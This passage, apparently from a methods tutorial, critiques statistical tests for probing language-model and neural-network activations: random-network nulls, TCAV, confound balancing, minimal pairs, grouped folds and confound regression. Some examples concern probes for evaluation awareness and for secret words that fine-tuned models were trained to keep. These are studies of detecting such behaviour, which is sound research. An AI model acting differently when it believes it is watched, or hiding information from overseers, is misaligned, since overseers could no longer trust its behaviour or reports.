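The first used 1,000 film reviews from IMDb and BERT. At each layer, it averaged the activations of a review's tokens and used a linear probe to predict from the average whether the review was positive. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the 100 random copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a growing advantage over them.

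Random networks can do well here because their activations still depend on the words. A random network gives "terrible" an arbitrary vector, but it uses the same vector every time, and the random layers do not completely scramble it. The average activation over a review therefore retains some information about which words occurred, and a probe can use this to learn that "terrible" goes with negative reviews.

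In the second experiment, logistic regression probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of annotated news text. Probes trained on BERT did much better than an easy baseline that always gives the most common tag. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights, and the margin was much smaller.

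In the third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M on their names. The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that their predictions account for. This time, the null networks kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in their layers. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores.

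A difference of 25 standard deviations can still be a small effect, because the unit is the spread among the random networks, which can be tiny when they all start from the same word vectors. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect either, since with 100 draws it is 0.0099 for any score that beats them all. Comparing R² directly is more informative, and by that measure most of the geographic information came from the word vectors and the layers added a little.

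### What failing to beat a random network means

BERT's activations in the first experiment do contain information about sentiment, since a probe predicted sentiment from them well above chance. The activations of the random copies, which received the same reviews, contain it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, and recommends looking at how much the trained network adds beyond the random one.

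Whether a random network is the right null depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to detect angry customers from a model's activations needs only a probe that works on new messages. A researcher who claims that the model learned to represent anger also needs to compare the probe's score with scores from random networks. Even then, a non-significant result could come from too few sentences or from random networks whose scores vary a lot.

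He and colleagues show how much the choice of null can matter for the same probe. They trained probes for several tasks on the final activations of Pythia-6.9B and on the activations of the same model before training. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed below 0.56 on every task in this table.

| What the probe predicts | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the subject in "The keys to the cabinet" is singular or plural | 0.60 | 1.00 |
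| Which of two numbers in a question is larger | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The three results look equally strong when compared with shuffled labels, but only the first shows a large gain over the untrained model. He and colleagues suggest that the probe for numbers learns a value for each number from its token, since individual numbers appear in both the training and test data. They conclude that this probe does not show that the model encodes the comparison.

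A probe can score higher on a trained network than on a random one because of a confound. For example, the trained network might represent sentence length more clearly. If length correlates with politeness in the data, a politeness probe would then score higher even if the activations don't represent politeness. A random network can also be too weak a baseline. Li, Cotterell and Sachan found that probes had more trouble memorising words from a randomised GPT-2 than from the trained one, so part of a trained network's advantage may be that its activations make words easier to tell apart.

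### Do more training runs make a concept significant?

Some studies repeat the real analysis many times and use the variation between runs to judge significance. The best-known example is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how much a concept such as stripes influences an image-recognition network's prediction of a class such as zebra. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). TCAV has three steps.

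1. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The direction v of its weights is the concept activation vector.
2. For each zebra image, calculate how the network's zebra score h changes as its activation a moves slightly in that direction. This is the sensitivity, S = ∇h(a)·v.
3. Count the zebra images with positive sensitivity. Their share is the TCAV score, and 0.5 means that the direction has no consistent effect.

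Kim and colleagues recognised that a set of randomly chosen images would also produce a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, they typically repeated the training 500 times, each time with a different batch of random images for comparison, and used a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differed from 0.5. They reasoned that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across runs. They also halved the significance threshold to correct for multiple tests.

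The t-statistic for n runs with mean score m and standard deviation s is

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

If the mean score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a t-test against 0.5 gives t = 1.1 and p = 0.28 with 30 runs. With 500 runs on the same network and concept, it gives t = 4.5 and p ≈ 0.00001. Because t grows with the square root of the number of runs, any mean other than exactly 0.5 will eventually become significant.

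A meaningless concept will usually have a mean score other than 0.5, because all its runs share the same concept images. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes the vector's randomness to the choice of concept images and the choice of random images, but the 500 runs vary only the random images. If a researcher collects 50 unrelated photographs and calls them a concept, each run will separate the same 50 photographs from a new random batch. The resulting vectors will resemble each other and tend to give similar scores, so consistency across runs is poor evidence that a concept is meaningful.

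The theory in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) supports this argument, though it was developed for a different purpose. Wenkmann and Garreau show that, for a fixed set of concept images, the vector converges to a limit as the number of random images grows. The variance of the mean TCAV score over s runs falls in proportion to 1/s. They recommend averaging over several runs to get a stable score, partly because the score from a single run can stay variable however many random images it uses, as sensitivities near zero keep switching sign. This is good advice for estimating the score of a particular set of concept images, but it does not show how far the score of a meaningless set would typically be from 0.5.

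Later studies compare concept vectors directly with random ones. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains 30 vectors for each concept, as well as vectors that separate one random set of images from another. It then tests whether the two groups have the same mean score, at p < 0.01. This replaces the assumed 0.5 with a measured baseline. But it still counts 30 vectors from one set of concept images as 30 independent observations, so adding runs can again make a small difference significant.

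The solution is to count each concept once. The researcher collects many random sets of images to serve as random concepts, puts each through the whole procedure with the same number of runs, and records its mean score. The p-value is roughly the share of random concepts whose means are at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept's mean. If the random concepts' means have a standard deviation of 0.08 around 0.5, about 80% of them will be at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept's mean of 0.52, so p is about 0.8. More runs make each mean more precise but do not reduce the differences between the random concepts.

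Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured how often TCAV's t-test gives false positives. They chose pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks, and counted every significant result as a false positive. The t-test was significant for 100% of the pairs, even after correction for multiple tests. Their alternative test shuffled the labels of the concept images and retrained the vector for each null draw, and it measured the effect of a full step along the vector instead of the slope. With this test, 5% of the colour results and 13% of the texture results were significant before correction, and none were significant after it.

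They also varied the test and the measure separately for textures and sharks. These are the shares of significant results before correction.

| Null | Full step along the vector | TCAV's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled concept labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Shuffling did better than the t-test with both measures, but it still flagged 60% of the results with TCAV's slope. These percentages probably come from few tests. Three textures at five layers would make 15 tests, and 13% of 15 is about two. Pfau and colleagues also left out the added 1 in the p-value, but with their 500 shuffles this raises a 5% false-positive rate to only 5.2%.

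A more likely reason for the 60% is a mismatch between the null and the claim. Shuffling the labels produces vectors that correspond to nothing in particular. A network trained on photographs probably does represent texture, so a real texture vector differs from these noise vectors whether or not the network uses texture to recognise sharks. Random directions have the same weakness as a baseline, probably to a greater degree, because activations vary mostly along relatively few directions, which a random one will largely miss. Some of the results may also have been correct. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know whether the network ignores texture when it recognises a shark.

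## Can the data be chosen so that the confound cannot help?

Shuffling within strata leaves the confound in the data and tests whether the probe does better than the confound alone would allow. Researchers can also choose the data so that the confound no longer predicts the label.

### Confound or part of the concept?

Before removing a correlated feature, a researcher has to decide whether it belongs to the concept. That depends on what the researcher wants to claim, so no statistical test can settle it. In a study of politeness, length is reasonable to control for, because a short sentence can be as polite as a long one. But balancing words such as "please" and "thank you" would remove most of the usual signs of politeness, and a low score would then not show that the network does not represent politeness.

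In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes on sentences that state a person's gender, then applied them to sentences that name a profession but no gender. In six language models, the probes separated male-dominated professions from female-dominated ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. Occupation is a confound in a test of whether a model registers stated gender, but in a study of stereotypes the separation by occupation is the finding.

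Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, had to make the same decision for 17 concepts, including hedging, causation and academic tone. To find probes that relied on the wrong words, Agarwal masked the tokens most strongly associated with another concept and measured each probe again. A shift in AUROC of more than 2% in at least one of three models counted as contamination. Few pairs of concepts failed this test, except those among causation, contrast and conditionality, which writers all express with connecting words. Agarwal kept this overlap as genuine shared signal.

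That is defensible, but a high score for one of the three would then not be specific to that concept. The test is also uninformative for causation and contrast, whose probes scored below chance even before the masking. It covers only words linked to the other concepts on the list, so it can't detect a difference in topic or source.

### Ways to break the link

| Design | Assumption | Cost | What can still help the probe |
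|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the classes on a confound | The researcher has measured the confound, and the classes overlap on it | Examples without a counterpart | Unmeasured features, and differences too fine for the matching |
| Subsampling to equal cells (counterbalancing) | Every combination of concept and confound occurs | Every cell shrinks to the size of the rarest | Features peculiar to the rare cells |
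| Minimal pairs | The edit changes the concept and nothing else | Writing and checking each pair | Anything else the edit changes |
| Crossed design | Every combination can be found or written | More cells for every added factor | The source of each cell, if the sources differ |
| Holding out whole templates, sources or topics | The confound does not carry over to the held-out groups | Far fewer independent units | Any confound that all the groups share |

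### Equal numbers in all four cells

The 1,000 sentences in the politeness example consist of 450 long polite ones, 50 short polite ones, 50 long rude ones and 450 short rude ones. To balance them, the researcher keeps all 50 sentences in each small group and draws 50 at random from each large group. This leaves 200 sentences and discards 80% of the data.

If the network stores only length, the polite activations now average (0.5 − 0.5)u = 0, and so do the rude ones. The false politeness direction disappears, and a probe's expected accuracy on new balanced sentences is only 50%. Suppose the network also stores politeness, so that an activation is s·u + p·v plus noise, where p is +1 for a polite sentence and −1 for a rude one. The difference between the class averages is then 1.6u + 2v in the full collection, which mixes length with politeness, but only 2v in the balanced collection.

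Choosing the data this way makes the test less sensitive. With a fifth of the sentences held out, the researcher now has 40 test sentences instead of 200. To reach p < 0.05 against guessing, a probe must get at least 26 of 40 right (65%), compared with 113 of 200 (56.5%).

An easier option is to balance only the test sentences and train on all the rest. A probe that learned "long means polite" would still score 50% on them. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) note in *The Same Analysis Approach* that balancing the test data makes such a test valid, and that balancing the training data as well gives it power. Hai and Li made gender correlate with whether a sentence was about a profession or a personal trait, but only in the training data. AUROC on balanced test data fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8, which illustrates the power lost when training data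 are unbalanced. Both figures are rough, because each comes from a single draw of the training data.

Balancing can also make another confound worse. Suppose the short polite sentences are all thank-yous and the long rude ones are all complaints, and balancing raises each group's share of its class from a tenth to a half. If the network stored only whether a sentence is a thank-you or a complaint, a probe could reach 75% accuracy on the balanced sentences, compared with 55% on the original ones.

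Matching the data on one feature does not control for the others. In Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the users' messages had a median of 113. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and, for each bin, drew as many user messages as there were questions. The probe trained on these sets, which were closely matched in length, still relied on format.

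Subsampling is impossible if some cells are empty. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that a probe could separate types of reasoning perfectly using format alone, and recommends new benchmarks in which deductive, inductive and abductive tasks share a format, number of options and vocabulary. Devbunova filled such cells with rewritten messages and conversational test items, so that the design crossed context with format. But Devbunova had matched length for only two of the four cells, and the conversational test items were shorter, so length could have helped the probe trained on all four.

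Taking each class from its own source is the opposite of crossing, because the source then predicts the label perfectly. Agarwal did this for several concepts to stop probes from learning subject matter, for example by using scientific abstracts as academic text and Reddit posts as non-academic text. For five of the six concepts with scores near the maximum, the two classes came from different datasets, so those scores could reflect the concept, the source or both.

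### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the concept, such as "Send me the file" and "Please send me the file". The probe cannot use anything the two texts share to tell them apart.

Hai and Li built 340 pairs each for gender, race, religion and age by changing one phrase in a template, for instance "man" to "woman". Probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all four attributes in all six models. The templates cannot explain this, since both members of a pair use the same one. But a probe can separate the pairs just by detecting the changed phrase, so the result is weak evidence that the models represent gender in any richer sense.

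The separation between classes can also vary widely while the AUROC stays perfect. Hai and Li measured the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within them and found values from about 8 to 40. These values fell by about half after another language model paraphrased the pairs. For age in GPT-2 Small, the value fell from 18.8 to 7.6, while the AUROC stayed at 1.000.

Pairs produced by a language model need checking, because the rewriting can add new cues. Some of Devbunova's reformatted messages contained an "Answer:" field that the rewriting model had already filled in. These filled-in fields partly hid the confound, since the probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with them and 94–95% without them.

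Even a careful edit changes some wording along with the concept. *CG-Probes* (2026) therefore compares edits to patients' questions that change the grade a probe should give with edits that only paraphrase. For two grading criteria, edits that changed the correct grade moved the probe's score 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as paraphrases did. This comparison is more informative than accuracy on the pairs alone because it also estimates how much wording affects the score.

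### Which examples go in the test set?

A random split can put one member of a minimal pair in the training data and the other in the test data. The two activations are nearly the same but have opposite labels. A probe with thousands of weights can fit the training member's label, and it will then tend to give the test member the same label, which is wrong.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found a data-splitting error in an analysis of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe had to tell whether a passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge, and each example had a contradicting and a non-contradicting version. With a random split, which could put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below chance. When both versions of each example were kept in the same set, it was 56%.

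The same error might explain some below-chance scores in PoolBench. Agarwal built seven concepts from passages paired with rewritten versions that lacked the relevant words and differed in length by at most 25 tokens. Four of these concepts had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41, which Agarwal describes as near chance and attributes to a limit of the models' representations. But with about 1,400 passages per concept, luck would rarely move the AUROC more than about 0.04 from 0.5. Splitting pairs across folds would produce scores like these, and if that happened, they are weak evidence about what the models represent.

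Counterbalancing can fail in a similar way. Görgen and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment with four runs. A person sees conditions A and B once in each run, in the order AB in two runs and BA in the other two. Suppose the measurement depends only on order, and is 10 for the first condition and 20 for the second. Over all four runs, A and B both average 15, so the design looks balanced.

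If we train a classifier on three runs and test it on the fourth, an AB run, the training data contain one AB run and two BA runs, so A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3. The classifier learns that A has the higher values, but in the test run A is 10 and B is 20, so it misclassifies both. The same happens whichever run is left out, so accuracy is 0%. Leaving out one AB run and one BA run together gives the correct accuracy of 50%.

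Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the confound itself to catch such problems. For the politeness probe, the researcher would replace each activation with the length of its sentence and repeat the whole procedure. If the design works, the accuracy is about 50%.

### New items or new sources?

Cross-validation splits the data into parts called folds. For each fold, it trains a probe on the other folds and tests it on that one. If the folds are random, the score estimates how well a probe would do on new items from the sources in its training data. This score can be much higher than the score on new sources, as the email example showed.

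Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, four for each of five words. Linear probes then classified the models' activations by secret word, with the original model as a sixth class. Accuracy was between 98% and 100%, compared with 16.7% for guessing, even when the prompts were unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?"

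Each copy contributed about 100 activations, and the folds were not grouped by copy. A probe could therefore have identified each of the 20 copies by any quirk of its training and memorized the word that went with it. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this and say the result does not establish that the concept can be decoded independently of the copy. For this question, the sample size is closer to 20 than to 2,000. The remedy is to keep all activations from a copy in the same fold.

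Bersia and Gaintseva also ran a test that comes close to this. They trained probes on one fine-tuning method and prompt type, with a single copy per word, and tested them on the others. When the fine-tuning method differed, the test copies were new to the probe. They report that the probes transferred broadly. This is better evidence for a trace of the word itself, although copies with the same word also shared some training data.

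The effect of grouping varies a lot between studies. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that random splits of rows built from the same items had inflated an earlier paper's results. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC of probes that detect corrupted reasoning by at most 0.003.

Grouping can matter in individual cases even when it barely changes the median. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probed for quantities that change slowly along a sequence, so a random split puts test positions between very similar training positions. Over 240 combinations of model and data, the median R² was 0.986 with random splits and 0.976 on entirely new sequences. For one combination, R² fell from 0.88 with a random split to 0.74 on new sequences, and to 0.64 when the test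 positions formed a continuous block.

A stricter test is to hold out a whole category of examples from training. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, which they still detected, so the probes probably don't rely only on the surface features of particular errors. But a confound can also be present in the held-out category. If polite sentences are longer in every topic, a politeness probe that relies on length will still pass a test on new topics.

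Transfer scores also need to be compared with a null distribution. Yen's probe, trained on question answering, reached an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer on a different task, in which the model either corrected or copied an altered date. The comparison held the instruction and type of text constant. But 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same examples, so a high score could easily occur by chance. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and it did not beat them even there when Yen drew the random directions to follow the spread of the activations being tested.

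### Does a direction survive a change of wording?

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined minimal pairs with a crossed design to study evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six introductions that tell a model it is being evaluated and six that tell it that it is in ordinary use, and put each before the same task texts. Pairing every evaluation introduction with every ordinary-use introduction gives 36 directions, each the difference between the average activations under the two introductions. The task texts are identical, so any difference must come from the introductions.

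If the directions captured the idea of being evaluated, they would be similar whatever the wording. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In ten models, directions from the same pair of introductions but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of introductions had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variance was common to all the directions, 40% depended on the evaluation introduction and 32% on the ordinary-use introduction.

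The wording also changed the conclusions about model size. Noël scored the directions on 400 other prompts, using the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. These are the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same evaluation introduction and three different ordinary-use introductions.

| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
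| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service that answers an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could have reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size or that it shrinks, depending on whether they had tried only the first wording or only the last. Across all 36 combinations, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21. Two published studies found correlations with opposite signs, both within this range.

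A correlation over four models is fragile, but noise in the test prompts is not the main reason for the disagreement. When Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the prompts, the two sets correlated at 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. Differences between models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. More test prompts would barely help, and Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs at least nine wordings. The exact figures come from one model family, but two others also showed trends in both directions.

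The test prompts are also confounded, because the evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions and the other prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone reached 0.595. Nguyen and colleagues' baselines on the same collection used length and special characters, so they could not have revealed how different the vocabulary was. Noël also randomly flipped the sign of each pair's contribution to a set of published directions, which removes the directions' meaning. The resulting directions still scored between 70% and 116% of the published values.

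The cosine of 0.37 is still compatible with a shared direction. If the variance shares hold for other wordings, averaging all 36 directions would raise the common part from 27% to about 70%, because the parts specific to each introduction would mostly cancel. The average could still contain anything that all the evaluation introductions share, including vocabulary about tests and supervision. Testing it would also require a scoring set in which both classes have the same format.

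## What happens when a confound is regressed out of the activations?

Balancing the politeness data discarded 800 of the 1,000 sentences. Confound regression keeps every sentence and changes the activations instead. The researcher predicts each activation from the confound, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on what remains (the residual).

Let H be a matrix in which each row is the activation for one sentence, and let Z be a matrix in which the same row holds that sentence's confounds. Z also has a column of ones so that the regression can fit an intercept. The procedure has four steps.

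1. Fit the coefficients on the training sentences: B = (Z_trainᵀ Z_train)⁻¹ Z_trainᵀ H_train
2. Subtract the prediction from the training activations: R_train = H_train − Z_train B
3. Use the same coefficients for the held-out activations: R_test = H_test − Z_test B
4. Train the probe on R_train and test it on R_test.

In the original example the network stores only length, so an activation is s·u plus noise, where s is +1 for long sentences and −1 for short ones. Regressing the activations on s gives a coefficient of about u, and the residual is only noise. The probe's accuracy then falls from 90% to 50%, which shows that the original result was false. Free label shuffling did not detect this.

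### How much of the concept goes with the confound?

If the network also stores politeness (p = ±1), an activation is s·u + p·v plus noise. Politeness and length correlate at 0.8, so the best linear prediction of p from s is 0.8s. The regression treats that part of the politeness signal as length. Its coefficient is u + 0.8v, and apart from noise the residual is

s·u + p·v − s(u + 0.8v) = (p − 0.8s)·v

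The variance of p − 0.8s is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the regression has removed 64% of the concept's variance along with the confound. With several confounds, the remaining share is 1 − R², where R² is the share of the concept's variance that they jointly predict.

The effect on accuracy depends on the noise. For 90% of the sentences (long polite and short rude ones), the politeness signal shrinks from ±1 to ±0.2, and for the other 10% it grows to ±1.8. If the noise along v has a standard deviation of 0.5, a linear probe that reads politeness from v alone has these accuracies.

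| Correlation of concept and confound | Concept variance left | Accuracy after regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

When the concept and the confound have a correlation of 1, the coefficient is u + v and only noise remains, whatever the network stores. A low score after regression can therefore mean either that the network doesn't encode the concept or that the regression removed it. Adding confounds, even irrelevant ones, makes this problem worse. With 800 training sentences, 100 random variables would predict about 12.5% of the variance in politeness by chance.

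### Why the regression belongs inside the folds

Many researchers have fitted the regression once, on all the data, before splitting it. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tested this approach in a preprint, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. They predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. Brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 when estimated from grey matter and 0.65 when estimated from white matter. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and had a chance level of 0.5 here.

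| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No control | Up to about 0.85 |
| Brain size as the only input | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| Counterbalancing by dropping people | Often higher than with no control |
| Regression on the whole dataset | Below 0.5 in all white-matter analyses and some grey-matter ones |
| Regression within each training fold | About 0.70 |

A score below chance is strange because it means the classifier learned something but was reliably wrong. This happens because fitting the regression on the whole dataset makes the residuals exactly uncorrelated with the confound across the training and held-out data combined. If the confound closely tracks the label, the residuals are almost uncorrelated with the label too. Any chance difference between the classes in the training data must then be offset by an opposite difference in the held-out data.

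In the extreme case where the confound is identical to the politeness label, regressing it out across all 1,000 sentences gives polite and rude sentences exactly the same average activation. If polite sentences happen to average 0.01 higher than rude ones on one activation value in the 800 training sentences, they must average 0.04 lower in the 200 held-out ones, assuming equal classes in both parts, since 800 × 0.01 = 200 × 0.04. The probe learns the training differences, which are reversed in the held-out sentences. These reversals add up over thousands of activation values, so the probe gets the held-out sentences wrong. The counterbalanced brain-imaging design that Görgen and colleagues describe had 0% accuracy for the same reason.

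Snoek and colleagues confirmed this on random data with no effect. Accuracy after whole-dataset regression fell as the confound's correlation with the label rose and as they added features, reaching 0% with a perfect correlation and 1,000 features. When they fitted the regression within each training fold, accuracy stayed at 50% throughout, because a correlation between features and label in the training data no longer forced the opposite correlation in the held-out data.

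They suspect that this bias affected earlier findings. Todd and colleagues (2013) tried to decode from brain activity which rule a person was following, but could no longer do so once they regressed out reaction times on the whole dataset. Woolgar and colleagues (2014) controlled for reaction times at an earlier stage of the analysis and could decode the rule from many brain areas.

### Is counterbalancing biased?

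Snoek and colleagues found a different explanation for the high scores after counterbalancing: the people they dropped were harder to classify than the ones they kept. They dropped people until brain size no longer correlated significantly with gender, which left 117 of the 217 for grey matter and 131 for white matter. Performance should have fallen, because the classifier had less data and could no longer use brain size. In a simulated data set that they picked because it showed the effect most clearly, accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier got 75% of the dropped cases wrong and 20% of the retained ones.

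They call this a positive bias and compare it to circular analysis, in which researchers use the data to choose what to analyse. But the same pattern can appear when the choice depends only on the label and the confound. Suppose politeness and length push activations in opposite directions along v, so that an activation is (p − 0.8s)·v plus the same noise as before. A probe gets 69% of the original sentences right and 83% of the balanced set. Both figures are correct for their own mix of sentences, and the second is higher because balancing drops mostly long polite and short rude sentences, whose signal is only ±0.2.

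Snoek and colleagues considered this kind of masking unlikely in their brain data, where brain size correlates strongly with gender. They also describe the retained sample as unrepresentative of the population, which seems to describe the problem better than circularity does. When they simulated data with no real effect, accuracy after counterbalancing stayed at chance, so counterbalancing did not create a false positive. The preprint extends the criticism to counterbalancing before data collection, while the abstract of the journal version (2019) mentions only counterbalancing afterwards. Their result is a good reason not to report accuracy on balanced data as accuracy on the original data, but a weak reason to avoid balancing when testing whether the activations carry the concept at all.

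### Good folds do not restore lost signal

*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) compares regressing out the confound within the training data to balancing only the test set. It uses brain scans from 626 people in the CamCan study and 9,302 in UK Biobank. The table gives the average prediction error, in years for age and in test points for intelligence, with the error for shuffled labels in brackets.

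| Target and confound | No control | Regression within folds | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, head motion (CamCan) | 6.17 (16.00) | 9.30 (15.79) | 6.49 (15.21) |
| Fluid intelligence, age (CamCan) | 4.10 (6.05) | 5.59 (6.04) | 4.31 (4.60) |
| Age, head motion (UK Biobank) | 4.82 (6.95) | 8.23 (7.12) | 5.08 (7.26) |

In the UK Biobank data, regressing out head motion made the age predictions worse than those for shuffled labels. The scans do contain information about age beyond head motion, since the error on the balanced test set was 5.08 years, compared with 7.26 for shuffled labels. A researcher who relied on regression would have concluded that they don't. Chyzhyk and colleagues attribute the failure to the regression removing signal that age and motion share. Losing that signal would raise the error to the shuffled level, but does not by itself explain why the error went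 higher.

Neither method gave a significant result for intelligence, so the apparent success without controls may have come from age. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend regression for interpreting what a model has learned and balanced test sets for measuring how useful its predictions are. They warn that regression may remove all of the signal of interest when there are several confounds.

### When the confound determines the label

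*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* shows what can go wrong when the correlation is 1. The study tested whether Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers, represents three types of reasoning differently. The researchers took 250 questions for each type from a different benchmark:

- LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, which applies rules
- ARC-Challenge for induction, which generalises from examples
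- αNLI for abduction, which chooses the best explanation

A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy. After the researchers regressed out the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format explained the whole separation.

The regression would have given the same result whatever the model encoded, so it does not support this conclusion. Each type of reasoning came from one dataset, so the dataset determines the label. Regressing out the dataset subtracts each type's own average activation, which leaves all three types with the same average and nothing for a linear probe to learn. The probe would score 33% whether the model stored the type of reasoning perfectly and nothing about format, or stored only format. The study used ridge regression,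 which shrinks the coefficients and might leave a trace of the averages, but that trace would not distinguish between these two cases.

The paper acknowledges that including the dataset in the regression may remove genuine signal, and leaves a regression on only the number of options and response length for future work. A simulation would have revealed the problem earlier. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on simulated data as well as on the confounds. Here, the researcher would apply the regression to artificial activations that encode only the type of reasoning. A score of 33% would show that the analysis cannot detect the type of reasoning even when it is present.

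The study's other checks don't separate format from reasoning either. A probe for the source dataset also reached 100%, which was inevitable because its labels divide the questions in the same way as the reasoning labels. The reasoning probe was still nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options, so it did not depend on the number of options. The paper reports that a classifier given only the number of options reached 33.3%, but this figure looks wrong, because labeling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive gets 500 of 750 right, or 66.7%.

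The researchers also compared the model's written responses with descriptions of each type of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which they interpret as a sign that the model used largely the same strategy throughout. If that figure covers all 750 responses, it is about five standard deviations above chance, so the responses probably did differ between types. The subject matter of the benchmarks could explain that difference.

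Finally, they tried to change the model's reasoning by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. The direction was the difference between the average activations for two types of reasoning. They tested it on at most 15 questions that the model had previously got wrong. With this direction, the model answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The p-value was 0.286, which corresponds to five of the random directions doing at least as well. With 15 questions, the difference is little more than one question, so the test could have missed a substantial effect.

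Format remains a plausible explanation, especially since Devbunova's probe for evaluation awareness relied on it. But this experiment cannot distinguish format from an encoding of reasoning. Probing for subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA, as the paper suggests, would be more informative because every question would come from the same dataset.

### Nonlinear confounds and nonlinear probes

Linear regression removes only the part of the activations that a straight-line function of the confound can predict. Suppose one direction in the activations is high for sentences of medium length and equally low for short and long ones. A regression on length would have a slope of zero and remove nothing. If polite sentences tend to be of medium length, even a linear probe could use this direction to predict politeness. To remove such a pattern, the researcher can add squared length or a separate indicator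 for each range of lengths to Z. Chyzhyk and colleagues caution that a very flexible regression also fits chance patterns and may remove signal unrelated to the confound.

Regression can even add information about the confound to the activations, which a nonlinear probe can then detect. Suppose the network stores only politeness, p, and has no information about length, s, beyond what politeness carries. Regressing out length still subtracts 0.8s, and the residual p − 0.8s takes four values, one for each combination of politeness and length.

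| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Rude | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The average is zero for both long and short sentences, so a probe trained by logistic regression learns nothing about length. But a nonlinear probe that can distinguish the four values can identify the length of every sentence, whereas before the regression it could only have predicted length from politeness, with 90% accuracy.

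Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on real data in *Confound-leakage* by using the label itself as the confound. They predicted whether bank customers would open a term deposit, using a small decision tree, which classifies inputs through a short series of yes-or-no tests. The tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after they regressed the label out of the features, which was supposed to remove all information about it. To check whether the regression had uncovered real signal, they shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroyed its relation to the label. The AUROC was 0.48 before regression and 0.99 after it, so the information must have come from the regression. They had fitted the regression on the training data only, so that precaution does not prevent the leakage.

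One cause is features that take the same value for many examples. If a feature is exactly zero for most examples, the regression shifts those zeros by a tiny amount that depends on the confound, and a single threshold can then separate the classes. Most activations don't repeat a value this often, but some neurons are zero for most inputs. The same is true of features in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

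Regressing out the label improved the predictions of multilayer networks on seven of ten benchmark datasets and those of decision trees on eight. It made logistic regression worse, as intended. In the reasoning study, where the confounds also determined the label, a multilayer probe might therefore have scored far above the linear probe's 33.5% without that score being evidence about reasoning.

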